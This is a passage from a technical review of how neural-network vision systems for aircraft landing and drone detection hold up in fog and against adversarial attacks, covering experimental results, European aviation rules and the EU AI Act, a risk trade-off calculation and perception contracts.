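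| Fog coefficient β | Clear training | Clear and foggy training |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.11 | 0.047 | 0.314 |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

Fog training lowered the score in clear air by 9.1% and raised it at every fog level, most at 0.09. Whether it improves the average score depends on how often there is fog. If all the fog were of the lightest kind, the mixed training would raise the average once fog appeared in about 30% of frames. With fog of 0.09, it would do so at about 14%. These figures are rough because they treat all frames as equally important.

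Precision in clear air also fell, from 97.1% to 94.6%. This matters for warnings because the share of detections that were false rose from about 3% to 5%. Recall fell by a similar amount, from 91.9% to 89.6%.

Both detectors failed in fog mainly by missing drones. The remaining boxes stayed accurate, with an average IoU of about 0.75 at every fog level. The clear-trained detector lost a third of its score at the lightest fog level, which led Levy Birkental and colleagues to argue that comparing a single fog test with a clear-air test gives a poor picture of the risk.

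The simulated fog is crude. The dataset has no distances, so the program treats the center of the frame as far away and the edges as near. Levy Birkental and colleagues compared these assumed distances with the drones' sizes in the images and found almost no relation, which is unsurprising because the camera operator keeps the drone near the center. Even the lightest fog is quite heavy there. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, about 11% of the light from the center gets through, the same share as from a runway 3.7 km away at a visibility of 5 km. At β = 0.14 the share is 0.2%. The difference between black and white then shrinks to about half of one brightness step, so rounding removes most of what the detector could have used, and training cannot recover it.

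This matters for model-based training too. A search for the worst fog within this range would nearly always return the densest, which would train the network to report drones in empty gray frames. The range should stop at the densest fog in which the target is still visible.

The test fog also comes from the same program as the training fog, so the gains may be smaller in real fog. Levy Birkental and colleagues describe some evidence that training on simulated fog can help in real fog. Other researchers developed a method called WARLearn, which trains a general object detector so that its internal signals for a foggy image match those for the clear original. On real foggy photographs, the detector scored 52.6% mAP, 2.1 points better than the next-best method. Levy Birkental and colleagues also cite a road-scene detector, combining a camera with laser ranging, that recovered about 27 of the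 43 points it lost in fog, but its clear-air performance fell by 8%. Two quite different systems thus lost just under a tenth of their clear-air performance, though both tests used artificial fog.

Neither kind of evidence covers attacks, so the effect of fog training on adversarial robustness is unknown.

### Simulated weather for landing

Nobody can fly the same approach repeatedly in sunshine, fog and snow from exactly the same positions, so matching clear and bad-weather images of a landing have to come from a simulator or a generative model. Pal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Modeling with Regularized Spatial Transformer Networks for All Weather Crosswind Landing*, use both. The authors work at Honeywell, an aerospace supplier. Their system has four parts:

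1. A flight simulator renders approaches to Atlanta's main airport in clear weather, rain, fog and snow.
2. A diffusion model, which generates images from text, learns from those renderings. It receives a prompt such as "An aircraft is landing in heavy fog". A depth map lets the weather thicken with distance, and an edge map keeps the runway and buildings in place.
3. A second network learns to turn each bad-weather image back into its clear original.
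4. A YOLOv8 detector finds the runway's markings, centerline and number in the cleaned image, after another network has corrected for the aircraft's roll.

In flight, the second network cleans each camera frame without the diffusion model, and the result goes to the pilot's display and the detector.

Training the diffusion model on the simulator's weather lowered the Fréchet inception distance of its images from 12.06 to 8.46. This standard measure of realism compares the statistics of two sets of images, and a lower value means they are more alike. Without that training, the model sometimes put buildings right beside the runway or drew extra lines on it. The measurement used the simulated dataset, so the drop probably shows a closer match to the simulator's weather, not necessarily to real weather.

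Pal and colleagues also trained the cleaning network jointly with the diffusion model's predictions, so that it would learn to undo them. This raised the detector's mAP from 0.68 to 0.76 on images rotated by 5 degrees. They report detection scores by roll angle, not by weather, and do not compare cleaned images with uncleaned ones, so the results do not measure how much the cleaning helps in fog. The only real photograph in the evaluation is a clear one from Brazil, to which the diffusion model added rain, fog and snow. The system has not been tested in real bad weather or under attack.

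### Combining methods, cleaning images or switching networks

The experiments on combining methods suggest that gains against different corruptions can add up. Adding stylized images to adversarial noise and adding RLAT to AugMix both improved the average. Adding real robustness to attacks is harder. Rusak and colleagues cite Tramèr and Boneh, who proved for a simple classification task that robustness to L∞ attacks does not carry over to L1 attacks or to rotations and shifts, or the reverse. Kireev and colleagues cite a study in which training against one kind of perturbation sometimes made a network weaker against another. Neither result rules out a network that is fairly good at everything, but both suggest that a developer has to train for each threat and should expect some loss of performance.

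AdvProp, which nearly avoided the fog loss on CIFAR-10, is a partial compromise. At test time it uses only the normalization layers trained on clean images, not those trained on attacked images, so its defense against attacks may be weak. Kireev and colleagues found that mixing clean and attacked images without separate layers was no better than training on attacked images alone.

Cleaning the image first, as Pal and colleagues do, leaves the detector unchanged, but it cannot recover detail that the camera did not record. At 6 km in a visibility of 5 km, a runway that differs from the grass by a tenth of the brightness range in clear air differs by less than one brightness step in the camera's image. A cleaning network that still shows a sharp runway there has filled in most of it from its training. The detector could then report a false runway instead of missing a real one, and a pilot looking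 at the cleaned picture could not easily tell. Levy Birkental and colleagues also cite a study in which removing haze before detection helped in fog but added artifacts and false detections to clear images. The cleaning network also gives an attacker another network to target.

The other alternative is to keep two networks and switch between them. In the drone study, a perfect switch would keep the score of 0.567 in clear air and the better score in fog, so the 9.1% loss would disappear. A real switch would make some errors. Mistaking the lightest fog for clear air lowers the score by 0.123, while mistaking clear air for fog lowers it by only 0.052, so doubtful frames should go to the fog-trained network. Dense fog seems easy to recognize. The image monitor that Dario and colleagues tested rejected nearly all runway images in strong fog, and the same signal could select a network instead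 of rejecting the frame.

Switching between networks does not make either one robust to both threats. If the clear-weather network has adversarial training and the fog network does not, an attacker can wait for fog, or can try to alter the image so that the switch picks the weaker network. If the switch relied on the visibility reported by the airport instead, altering the image would not affect which network it picks. An attacker could still wait for fog, and only a fog network trained and tested against attacks would address that.

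## What do aviation rules ask for?

European aviation texts cover bad weather under the development and testing of the network and deliberate attacks mainly under information security, so a developer needs separate evidence for each. Much of this material is still guidance or draft. Neither the EU AI Act nor the concept paper from Europe's aviation regulator specifies how robust a network must be.

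### The European concept paper

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their equipment in the EU. Its main guidance on neural networks is a concept paper on "Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications" (Issue 02, March 2024). Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems cooperate with them and may act under their oversight. A detector that only marks the runway on a pilot's display would probably be Level 1, while one that steers the aircraft as the pilot supervises would probably be Level 2.

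In the foreword, EASA calls the paper a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but it may still refer an applicant to the paper during certification. Authorities can also impose a special condition, an extra requirement for technology that the existing rules don't cover. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, a special condition from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, lists the first issue of EASA's paper as advisory material, alongside the established standards for aircraft software and electronics.

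In Issue 02, EASA includes a partly worked example of a visual landing guidance system, developed with the company Daedalean.

### Objectives for conditions, stability and robustness

EASA gives each objective a code. Slides that EASA (2024) presented at its AI Days conference paraphrase the objectives most relevant here. The slides express the views of three contractors and come from MLEAP, an EU-funded project in which the contractors looked for practical ways to meet the objectives.

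| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD) |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the ODD and the datasets are appropriate |
| LM-02 | Set metrics and acceptable levels for stability and robustness |
| LM-04 | Provide quantifiable guarantees of generalization to new data |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained network |
| LM-13 | Verify the robustness of the trained network in adverse conditions |

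Under LM-02, the applicant proposes the acceptable level, and the authority can accept or reject it. For example, an applicant could propose that the detector must find 99.9% of runways from 2 km away when visibility is 5 km.

The ODD has to fit what the camera can record. If a developer declares a visibility of 5 km and a detection range of 6 km, haze will leave almost no contrast between the runway and the grass at that range, and no training method could make detection reliable. DM-08 is the natural place to catch this mistake, before anyone trains a network.

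The MLEAP project's three aviation examples define their operating conditions with very different precision. A system that looks for lightning and dent damage on parked aircraft works on pictures taken in "acceptable lighting and blur conditions". A speech recognizer for air traffic control accepts audio that scores 3.8 on PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality. A collision-avoidance system for drones has numerical ranges for its inputs. A runway camera takes in whole pictures, like the damage detector, but its developer could set a measured limit on contrast or blur, as the speech example does for audio quality.

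### Stability and robustness are different objectives

A draft standard from ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, defines stability as an AI system's ability to give the same output under specified changes to its input. In symbols, for a network f, an image x and a set of permitted changes Δ,

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \in \Delta$$

If Δ is a ball of radius ε, a certified radius proves this property. The draft is not an aviation text, and EASA may accept a looser test, which requires only that small input changes cause small output changes. Under either test, adversarial training can help with LM-12 even if the developer isn't concerned about attackers, because sensor noise could cause the same small input changes.

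A network that misses the runway in every image is perfectly stable, so LM-13 is the more relevant objective for fog, at least for fog within the ODD. Aviation engineers also use "robustness" in a sense that is older than both machine-learning senses. DO-178C, the software standard, defines it as the extent to which software keeps working correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions.

The MLEAP slides list three families of methods for showing robustness: empirical, statistical and formal. Formal methods suit small changes that a developer can describe exactly. For weather, developers will mostly need empirical and statistical methods.

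A statistical claim about fog takes a lot of data. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that the detector misses at most one runway in a thousand at 5 km visibility, and that it misses none in a test of n independent images. The number of images needed follows from

$$(1-0.001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 2{,}995$$

A camera at 30 frames per second records about 2,450 frames as an aircraft descends from 6 km to 280 m at 70 m/s. All the frames show the same runway in the same haze, so they are closer to one sample than to 2,450, even though the frame count is nearly high enough. The developer would need images from thousands of approaches, or a good argument for using simulated ones.

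Werner (2026) notes that EASA does not specify which tools and processes to use, and so proposes some in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*. One step is to derive the operational design domain (ODD) of the part that contains the network from the conditions in which the whole system will operate. For a landing camera, that would mean turning "daylight approaches in at least 5 km visibility" into limits on runway width in pixels, contrast and blur.

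### Where the concept paper puts attacks

The objectives on stability and robustness belong to learning assurance, the work that shows a developer has found and corrected errors in the data and training. EASA covers information security in a different part of Issue 02, next to the safety assessment, and uses an additional set of risk levels to scale the effort for the information-security objectives.

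Applicants have to identify security risks that could affect safety, including threats that arise only because the system uses machine learning, such as images designed to fool a network. They can respond to this threat without changing the network. If nobody outside the aircraft can reach the link between the camera and the computer, protecting that link may work better against pixel-level attacks than adversarial training would.

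The two parts are not completely separate, since one PGD test could provide evidence for both. To show stability, the developer would report how often the output changed within a given radius. The same result matters for security only if a real attacker could make changes of that kind and size.

An EASA (2026) paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation regulators makes a similar division. It lists robustness testing under AI assurance, as part of the evidence that a system works within its declared domain. It lists cyber threats under operational monitoring, along with data drift and misuse, as something to detect and manage after deployment.

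### Articles 15 and 108 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It covers robustness and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs.

Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within itself or in its environment. The Act's introductory recitals add "unexpected situations", which describes fog better than "errors" or "faults" does. Paragraph 4 allows a developer to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A landing system that switches to radio guidance when its camera images show too little might therefore comply without finding runways in fog, provided that it recognizes when to switch.

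Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity and names adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Developers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks and to control their effects. Adversarial training could be one of these measures, though the paragraph does not require it.

Which paragraph applies depends on the cause of the failure, not on the size of the input change or the method a developer uses to search for failures. An error caused by random noise falls under paragraph 4, and one caused by calculated noise of the same size falls under paragraph 5. The cybersecurity of AI systems also has its own draft European standard, *prEN 18282* (2026).

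For aviation, the Act works mainly by changing existing sector law. Article 108 amends the EU's basic regulation on civil aviation, under which EASA operates. When the European Commission adopts further rules on AI systems that serve as safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2, which includes Article 15). The amendment covers airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft.

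"Take into account" is weaker than "apply", so aviation rules could achieve the aims of Article 15 in a different way. The article's wording is therefore only a guide to what a certification team will eventually ask a developer to show.

### The proposed specifications

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA describes as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. The specifications form a general framework that is not tied to a particular type of aircraft or service. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover Level 1 and Level 2 systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning, with guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

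In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains several features that would affect a landing system:

- Organizations must define the operational domain and show that their training, validation and test data represent it.
- The specifications address how a system behaves on data from outside that domain.
- The first rules limit how critical a function an AI system may perform.
- Safety-related systems may not continue learning in service. Developers update the model offline, through a controlled and documented process.

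The first two points would require a developer to collect rain or night images before claiming that a system works in those conditions, and to show what happens if the aircraft meets them without such a claim. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns in the same article that at the limits of their design domain, systems may stop giving answers or may invent them without telling the user. The search-and-rescue detectors that found nobody in simulated low light failed in the first way.

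Existing rules provide a rough numerical basis for the limit on criticality. EASA's guidance for large airplanes expects a catastrophic failure to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the same calculation as before, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. A landing network would need other protection, such as an independent check of its position estimate, whichever kind of robustness it had.

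The ban on learning in service also rules out some methods for handling bad weather. Sun and colleagues tried updating a network's normalization layers on corrupted test images, and doing this in flight would probably count as learning in service.

The proposal is not yet final. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will connect the general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, in which a person may be remote from the operation or absent.

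EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists the regulations that EASA intends to amend, including the one on initial airworthiness, which governs the approval of new designs, and Part-IS, which governs how aviation organizations manage information security. Evidence of robustness to fog would most naturally fall under the airworthiness rules. Evidence of robustness to attacks could fall under both, because aircraft designs have their own security requirements, separate from those Part-IS sets for organizations.

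### Does a painted pattern count as an attack?

Aircraft certification distinguishes natural conditions from deliberate interference. EASA's specifications for large airplanes require systems to perform as intended under the aircraft's operating and environmental conditions (CS 25.1309) and separately require protection against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could endanger the aircraft (CS 25.1319). The security process standard, ED-202A in Europe and DO-326A in the United States, defines these interactions as human acts involving unauthorized access to, or misuse of, information or the aircraft's system interfaces. The definition includes malware and forged data but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming.

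An attacker who alters pixels between the camera and the computer clearly falls within it. One who paints a misleading pattern beside the runway probably doesn't, because the paint physically changes the scene while the camera and its data link work normally. One could argue otherwise, since the pattern deliberately feeds the aircraft false information, much as forged data does, but the exclusion of physical attacks makes that argument hard to defend.

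| Change to what the network receives | Most natural place in the texts |
|---|---|
| Fog within the declared visibility | ODD and robustness in adverse conditions |
| Random sensor noise | Stability |
| Worn markings or tire rubber on the runway | ODD and robustness in adverse conditions |
| Pixels altered on the camera's data link | Airworthiness security |
| Forged video on a drone's radio link | Airworthiness security, or its equivalent for drones |
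| Pattern painted beside the runway to mislead | Article 15(5) of the AI Act, but probably not airworthiness security |

The last row may be a gap in the rules. The safety assessment would cover tire rubber that happened to form a pattern that fooled the network, but it might leave the same pattern painted on purpose to the security team, whose definition excludes physical attacks. Airport security limits who can reach the runway, but a camera on approach also sees land outside the fence.

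EASA's concept paper offers one way to close the gap, because its security objectives address threats specific to machine learning. These seem to include a printed pattern that misleads a neural network but no human pilot. Article 15 also refers to inputs designed to cause a mistake, without requiring that they arrive electronically. The second proposal could settle this by stating whether the camera's view counts as an interface.

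### The joint industry standard and the FAA

EUROCAE and SAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are jointly preparing a process standard for developing and approving aviation products that contain AI. It is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EASA said in the 2024 concept paper that the work was still under way and that it expected to draw on the standard for accepted ways of meeting its objectives. The committee writing the standard, WG-114/G-34, is separate from WG-72/SC-216, which handles aeronautical security, so one document is less likely to cover both fog and attacks in detail.

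In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance, which is a plan rather than a rule. The FAA intends to proceed in small steps, rely on existing certification requirements and industry standards where it can, and treat systems that are fixed after training differently from those that keep learning. The same year, it proposed a general rule against intentional unauthorized electronic interactions, which it had until then handled through special conditions for individual aircraft. So the FAA also regulates deliberate electronic interference separately from failures.

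### Can evidence of one robustness replace the other?

Under EASA's objectives and Article 15, a developer cannot use robustness to attacks as evidence of robustness to weather, or the reverse. Article 15 requires both robustness and cybersecurity. EASA's concept paper has a separate objective for adverse conditions, so a developer who has verified that a network is stable under small input changes still has to verify it in fog.

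A robustness certificate at a stated radius could support the stability objective, and could also be used in the security assessment if an attacker could make changes of that size. It would not support a claim about performance in 5 km visibility, because haze at that visibility changes the image by far more than the radius. Testing three thousand foggy images without a miss would support that claim, but would not show what happens when an attacker chooses the worst pixel changes.

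The objectives also apply to the trained network itself. If a developer tests a detector in fog and then retrains it adversarially to satisfy the security team, they would have to repeat the fog tests because the earlier results came from a different network. The experiments on photographs suggest the new results could be worse.

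## Which robustness should a safety assessment put first?

For most landing systems, an assessment should start with weather inside the system's stated limits, because aircraft will meet it. How much effort then goes to attacks should depend on whether an attacker could reach the camera's data or change the scene in front of it. EASA's objectives and the EU AI Act call for both kinds of robustness without ranking them, so this order is a judgment based on the arguments below.

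Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues (2020), some of whom work at the aircraft maker Saab, also ask for both. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, they call reliability (which includes snow, heavy rain and fog) and security (which includes attacks) prerequisites for using neural networks in safety-critical systems. Requiring both does not help a developer whose adversarial training improves security but harms reliability, as it did for photographs in fog.

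### The case for weather and sensor degradation

A developer can measure how often aircraft meet bad weather, for example by using airport visibility records to count how many past approaches would have met fog. In *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, Thys, Macabiau and colleagues (a different Thys from the one behind the patch attack) design a camera-based backup for satellite navigation. They assume that weather prevents optical measurements on one approach in 20. They also allow for the onboard vision equipment failing on one approach in ten, because water droplets and dirt on the lens are common. A developer could replace both assumptions with measured rates.

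If we know how often a condition occurs, we can use a test result to calculate how often it will cause failures. If fog occurs on 5% of approaches and a detector fails on 1% of those, fog causes a failure on one approach in 2,000. Fog also doesn't adapt to the network, so the result stays valid while the network, the camera and the mix of weather stay the same. Results from attack tests go out of date faster because people develop stronger attacks. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count 18 proposed defenses that later attacks showed to be weaker than their designers had reported.

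Rusak and colleagues argue that common corruptions often matter more in practice than adversarial perturbations, but they base this on how common corruptions are. They do not compare the total risk from each, which also depends on how often each causes a failure and how serious those failures are.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that detectors already miss some ordinary stop signs and that wind sometimes blows signs over, so a self-driving car must cope when it detects no sign anyway. They doubt the value of a classifier that does worse on unaltered signs but resists imperceptible changes. The same doubt applies to a runway detector that misses more runways in haze but resists small pixel changes.

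The main objection is that an operator can choose not to use the system in fog. If pilots switch it off below 5 km visibility, poor performance in denser fog makes the system less useful, but not less safe. Thys and colleagues similarly accept that vision will often be unavailable. They allow satellite navigation to fail on one approach in 1,000, and their budget implies that vision may be unavailable on about 8% of approaches, 5% for weather and 3% for false alarms. If satellite and vision outages are independent, both systems are unavailable on only about eight approaches in 100,000.

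Weather robustness therefore matters for safety mainly inside the stated limits, or when conditions change without warning. A forecast won't include a water droplet on the lens or a patch of fog over the start of the runway. Training also can't solve every weather problem. Forsberg and colleagues expect that no single type of sensor will see through snow, fog and heavy rain, so a system meant for those conditions will probably need infrared or other sensors as well.

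### The case for adversarial robustness

Attacks have no stable rate, because their number depends on what attackers want and which tools they have. Ten years without an attack therefore doesn't show that the next year will be free of them. An attacker can also choose the worst moment, such as the last seconds before touchdown. Forsberg and colleagues single out autonomous landing as an aviation application where attacks are of particular interest.

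Thys and colleagues describe a backup system that switches to vision when satellite navigation fails, including when someone jams or spoofs the signal. Multiplying the two failure rates to get eight in 100,000 assumes that the failures are independent. That figure no longer applies if someone jams the satellite signal and attacks the camera at the same time. This is an inference from their design, since their budget does not include attacks on the camera.

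One attack can also work on many aircraft, because every aircraft of a type may run the same network. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes a printed pattern that isn't specific to one image, and notes that an attacker could share it online for others to print. Extra cameras offer little protection if they all see the same pattern and feed the same network. Fog affects all the cameras too, but the crew can usually see it coming, and the image monitor that Dario and colleagues tested rejected nearly every image in strong fog. Weather limits don't protect against a misleading pattern on a clear day.

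These are good reasons to defend the whole system against attacks, but weaker reasons to choose adversarial training, which helps only if it prepares the network for the attacks people would actually use.

### Does the training match the threat?

Adversarial training usually prepares a network for tiny changes to every pixel. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to make undetectable changes, and found no convincing example. Attackers usually have easier options, such as knocking over a stop sign, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and defeats every classifier.

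In a landing system, an attacker who controls the camera's data link could replay video of a different approach instead of changing each color value by 4/255. Small changes would help the attacker mainly if a pilot were watching the same picture, because the pilot might notice a replayed video. The small norm ball therefore has some relevance to aviation, but it covers only one of the attacks available to such an attacker.

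The norm ball describes physical attacks even less accurately. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) calls whole-image perturbations an unrealistic model of these attacks, and *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes norm-bounded attacks as tools for basic research, not models of real security scenarios.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested whether adversarial training with PGD protects face and traffic-sign classifiers against simulated physical attacks. The first attack added patterned eyeglass frames that covered 6.5% of the picture. The best adversarially trained network identified under 40% of faces correctly against strong versions of this attack, and its accuracy on unaltered faces fell by about 20 points to below 70%. The second attack put stickers on 40 stop signs, and the best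 adversarially trained network classified under 50% correctly against the stronger versions. Randomized smoothing did better on the signs, at slightly above 60%, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero on the faces.

The same networks were much more robust to the norm-bounded attacks they had trained on, so Wu and colleagues blame the mismatch between those attacks and the physical ones. They found that training instead on small rectangles, with the worst content and position a search could find, made networks much more robust to the physical attacks.

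Newer work is more favorable to adversarial training. *REAP* (2022) tested patches on more than 14,000 road signs from real driving scenes, with realistic lighting and perspective. Clearly visible patches fooled an undefended network on fewer than 28% of the signs and an adversarially trained one on only 1%. The training cost about five points of mAP on clean images. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, found that training on small whole-image changes gives some protection against patches. Their own method combines both kinds of change:

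1. Place a patch at a random position inside each object's box.
2. Divide it into smaller squares and keep the half where changes affect the loss most.
3. Add a change of at most 4/255 across the whole image.
4. Train the detector on the result.

A person detector trained this way scored 60.2% and 56.4% average precision against two kinds of adversarial clothing, although it had not been trained on such clothing. On the first kind, it beat the best earlier defense by 29.7 points. Training on patches alone worked poorly against the clothing, so the small whole-image changes were useful as part of a wider training mix.

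These results come from signs, faces and people, which a camera sees from close by and nearly face-on, whereas a landing camera sees the ground at a shallow angle. With the camera geometry of *LARD 2.0*, a 10-meter-square pattern painted on flat ground would be about four pixels wide and a quarter of a pixel tall from 2 km away on a 3-degree approach. Even at 280 m it would be about 31 pixels wide and less than two tall. An attacker would need a much longer pattern or an upright board. This rough calculation suggests that painted patterns are a smaller threat at long range than the tests on road signs might imply.

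### An illustrative break-even calculation

The numbers in this comparison are invented, except for the share of foggy approaches, which comes from the one-in-20 weather assumption of Thys and colleagues. Network A has ordinary training and network B has adversarial training.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in foggy approaches (5% of all approaches) | 1% | 5% |
| Failures in attacked approaches | 90% | 40% |

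Suppose that no approach is both foggy and attacked, and that neither network fails on the remaining approaches. With f as the share of foggy approaches, w as a network's failure rate in fog and q as its failure rate under attack, B has fewer failures when the share of attacked approaches exceeds

$$a^{*}=\frac{f\,(w_B-w_A)}{q_A-q_B}=\frac{0.05\times(0.05-0.01)}{0.90-0.40}=0.004$$

which is 1 approach in 250. The totals show how quickly the answer changes:

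| Attacked approaches | Failures of A per 10,000 approaches | Failures of B per 10,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 | 29 |
| 1 in 250 | 41 | 41 |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 65 |

An attack rate of one in 250 landings would be extraordinary for the whole industry. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) puts commercial traffic at roughly forty million flights a year, so that rate would mean about 160,000 attacked landings annually. A small fleet could reach it more easily. If a fleet made a million approaches a year, including 500 a day to one runway, a single misleading pattern beside that runway would affect 4,000 approaches in eight days, which is one in 250 of the fleet's annual total.

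The threshold also moves a lot when the inputs change, one at a time:

| Changed input | B is safer if attacks exceed |
|---|---|
| Fog on 1% of approaches | 1 in 1,250 |
| Fog on 20% of approaches | about 1 in 60 |
| B fails in 2% of foggy approaches | 1 in 1,000 |
| B fails in 20% of foggy approaches | about 1 in 50 |
| B fails in 80% of attacked approaches | 1 in 50 |
| B also fails on 1 more clear approach in 1,000 than A | about 1 in 170 |

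Clear approaches (last row) are so common that losing a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy on them lowers overall accuracy almost half as much as losing four points in fog. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, so a fair comparison has to include clear weather.

### What the calculation leaves out

**Severity.** The calculation counts every failure equally. Missing a runway may only interrupt the landing, while a convincing false position can lead the aircraft toward the ground in the wrong place. Forsberg and colleagues give the example of a system that mistakes a highway for a runway. In the risk budget used by Thys and colleagues, crew recovery reduces the risk from misleading guidance by a factor of 7 and the risk from a loss of guidance by a factor of 2,000. As a rough weighting, misleading guidance therefore counts about 286 times as heavily as a loss of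 guidance.

If every fog failure were a loss of guidance and every successful attack gave misleading guidance, the break-even rate would fall from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 71,000. That drop is probably too large, because the factor of 2,000 assumes that pilots can often finish the landing by eye, which is harder in fog, and because some attacks would only stop the system from detecting the runway. Even so, severity can matter far more than any of the inputs in the table.

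The case for B is also stronger if a monitor catches most fog failures but a smaller share of successful attacks. If it catches 95% of the fog failures and half of the attacks, the threshold falls to 1 in 2,500. Some monitors check whether the predicted runway keypoints fit together geometrically, which could expose a crude attack, but an attacker who knows about the check could try to move all the points consistently.

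B's 40% failure rate assumes that attackers keep using the kind of attack B trained on. If they switch to one that defeats both networks equally often, B loses its advantage and still does worse in fog. Attackers may also wait for fog, and the calculation includes no failure rate for attacks in fog.

Neither network would be acceptable if attacks were likely. Thys and colleagues allow undetected navigation errors on two approaches in ten million. They did not design that budget for attacks, but it gives a sense of scale. With a monitor that catches half of the successful attacks, network A would stay within the budget only if attacks occurred on fewer than about 1 approach in 2.3 million, and network B only if they occurred on fewer than 1 in a million. Adversarial training would slightly more than double the tolerable attack rate.

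### Turning conditions into limits with perception contracts

A pilot can't tell from failure rates when to stop trusting the camera. A perception contract can help, because it connects errors in the network's estimate to the path of the aircraft. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* introduced these contracts and applied them to a car that follows its lane and a farm robot that follows crop rows. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied them to aircraft landing.

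The contract assigns to each true position x a set M(x) of position estimates that the system must be able to tolerate. It has to meet two requirements:

- **Conformance:** in every allowed condition, the network's estimate at x falls inside M(x).
- **Correctness:** if the aircraft steers by any estimates inside these sets, it stays in the safe region.

If both hold, the landing is safe in those conditions, even though nobody has analyzed the network's internal calculations. Li, Yang and colleagues look for a suitable contract and a suitable set of conditions at the same time:

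1. Sample aircraft positions and conditions, render the images, and record the network's estimates.
2. Fit the typical estimate for each position and a radius around it that contains a chosen share of the estimates.
3. Compute all the paths the aircraft could take if its estimates stayed within that radius.
4. If every path is safe, stop. If some are unsafe, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, remove the conditions that cause the largest errors, and repeat.

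If all the paths from one group of starting positions leave the safe region at some moment, the method reports a counterexample instead.

They tested a simulated landing from 2.3 km away, with varying daylight and sun position. To know the true conformance to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, they needed

$$n=\frac{-\ln\delta}{2\varepsilon^{2}}$$

samples, which is about 34,500 for ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%. They used 40,000. After 12 rounds, the method had found a set of safe conditions. It excluded much of the very dim and very bright daylight, as well as a region of nearly normal daylight in which the sun's glare washed out the runway. Some fairly dim conditions stayed in because the sun made up for the weak daylight. A single minimum brightness would have missed this pattern.

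The limits separated safe conditions from unsafe ones quite well. All 30 test landings inside the limits were safe, while 8 of the 10 outside them were unsafe. In a second experiment, a simulated drone flew through gates in varying fog and light. All 20 flights inside the limits were safe, and 19 of the 20 outside them failed.

These results are still far from a safety proof. The landing contract contained only 92.4% of the sampled estimates, so about one in 13 failed the conformance requirement. Thirty safe landings show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Li, Yang and colleagues point out that the result depends on the sampled conditions matching those in service. The simulated aircraft flew at only 10 m/s, which gives the controller more time to correct errors than it would have in an airliner. The researchers also analyzed landing in fog and rain but left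 those results out of the paper.

In a later version, *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (2025), Li, Ji and colleagues require the aircraft to converge to within 3.6 m of its planned path. They found operating limits for simulated images and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow. The snow level has no physical unit, so an operator could not yet compare it with a weather report. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts to correct a system's perception, but researchers still check only by testing whether a system meets its contract.

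A developer could choose between networks by comparing the contracts built before and after adversarial training. The comparison would show whether the minimum safe visibility had risen, for example from 5 km to 6 km. Pilots and regulators could judge such a rise more easily than a drop in mAP.

Contracts could also improve attack tests. A contract built from random samples does not protect against chosen perturbations, but M(x) shows how large a position error the aircraft can tolerate. Testers could then count a failure only when an attack pushes the estimate outside M(x), instead of whenever the output changes. Both uses are suggestions, not published results.

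### A practical order of testing

The steps below are a proposal based on these arguments, not a procedure from any regulator.

1. **Test each stated condition separately.** Fog at a given visibility, rain, night, glare and a dirty lens each need their own images and their own acceptable failure rate. Include clear weather, since most approaches take place in it.
2. **Report the worst condition beside the average.** A detector that misses 0.1% of runways in nine conditions and 10% in fog has an average of about 1.1%, which hides the problem.
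3. **Turn the failures into operating limits.** Perception contracts are one way to do this. Where the system cannot reliably recognize that it has left its limits, test beyond them too.
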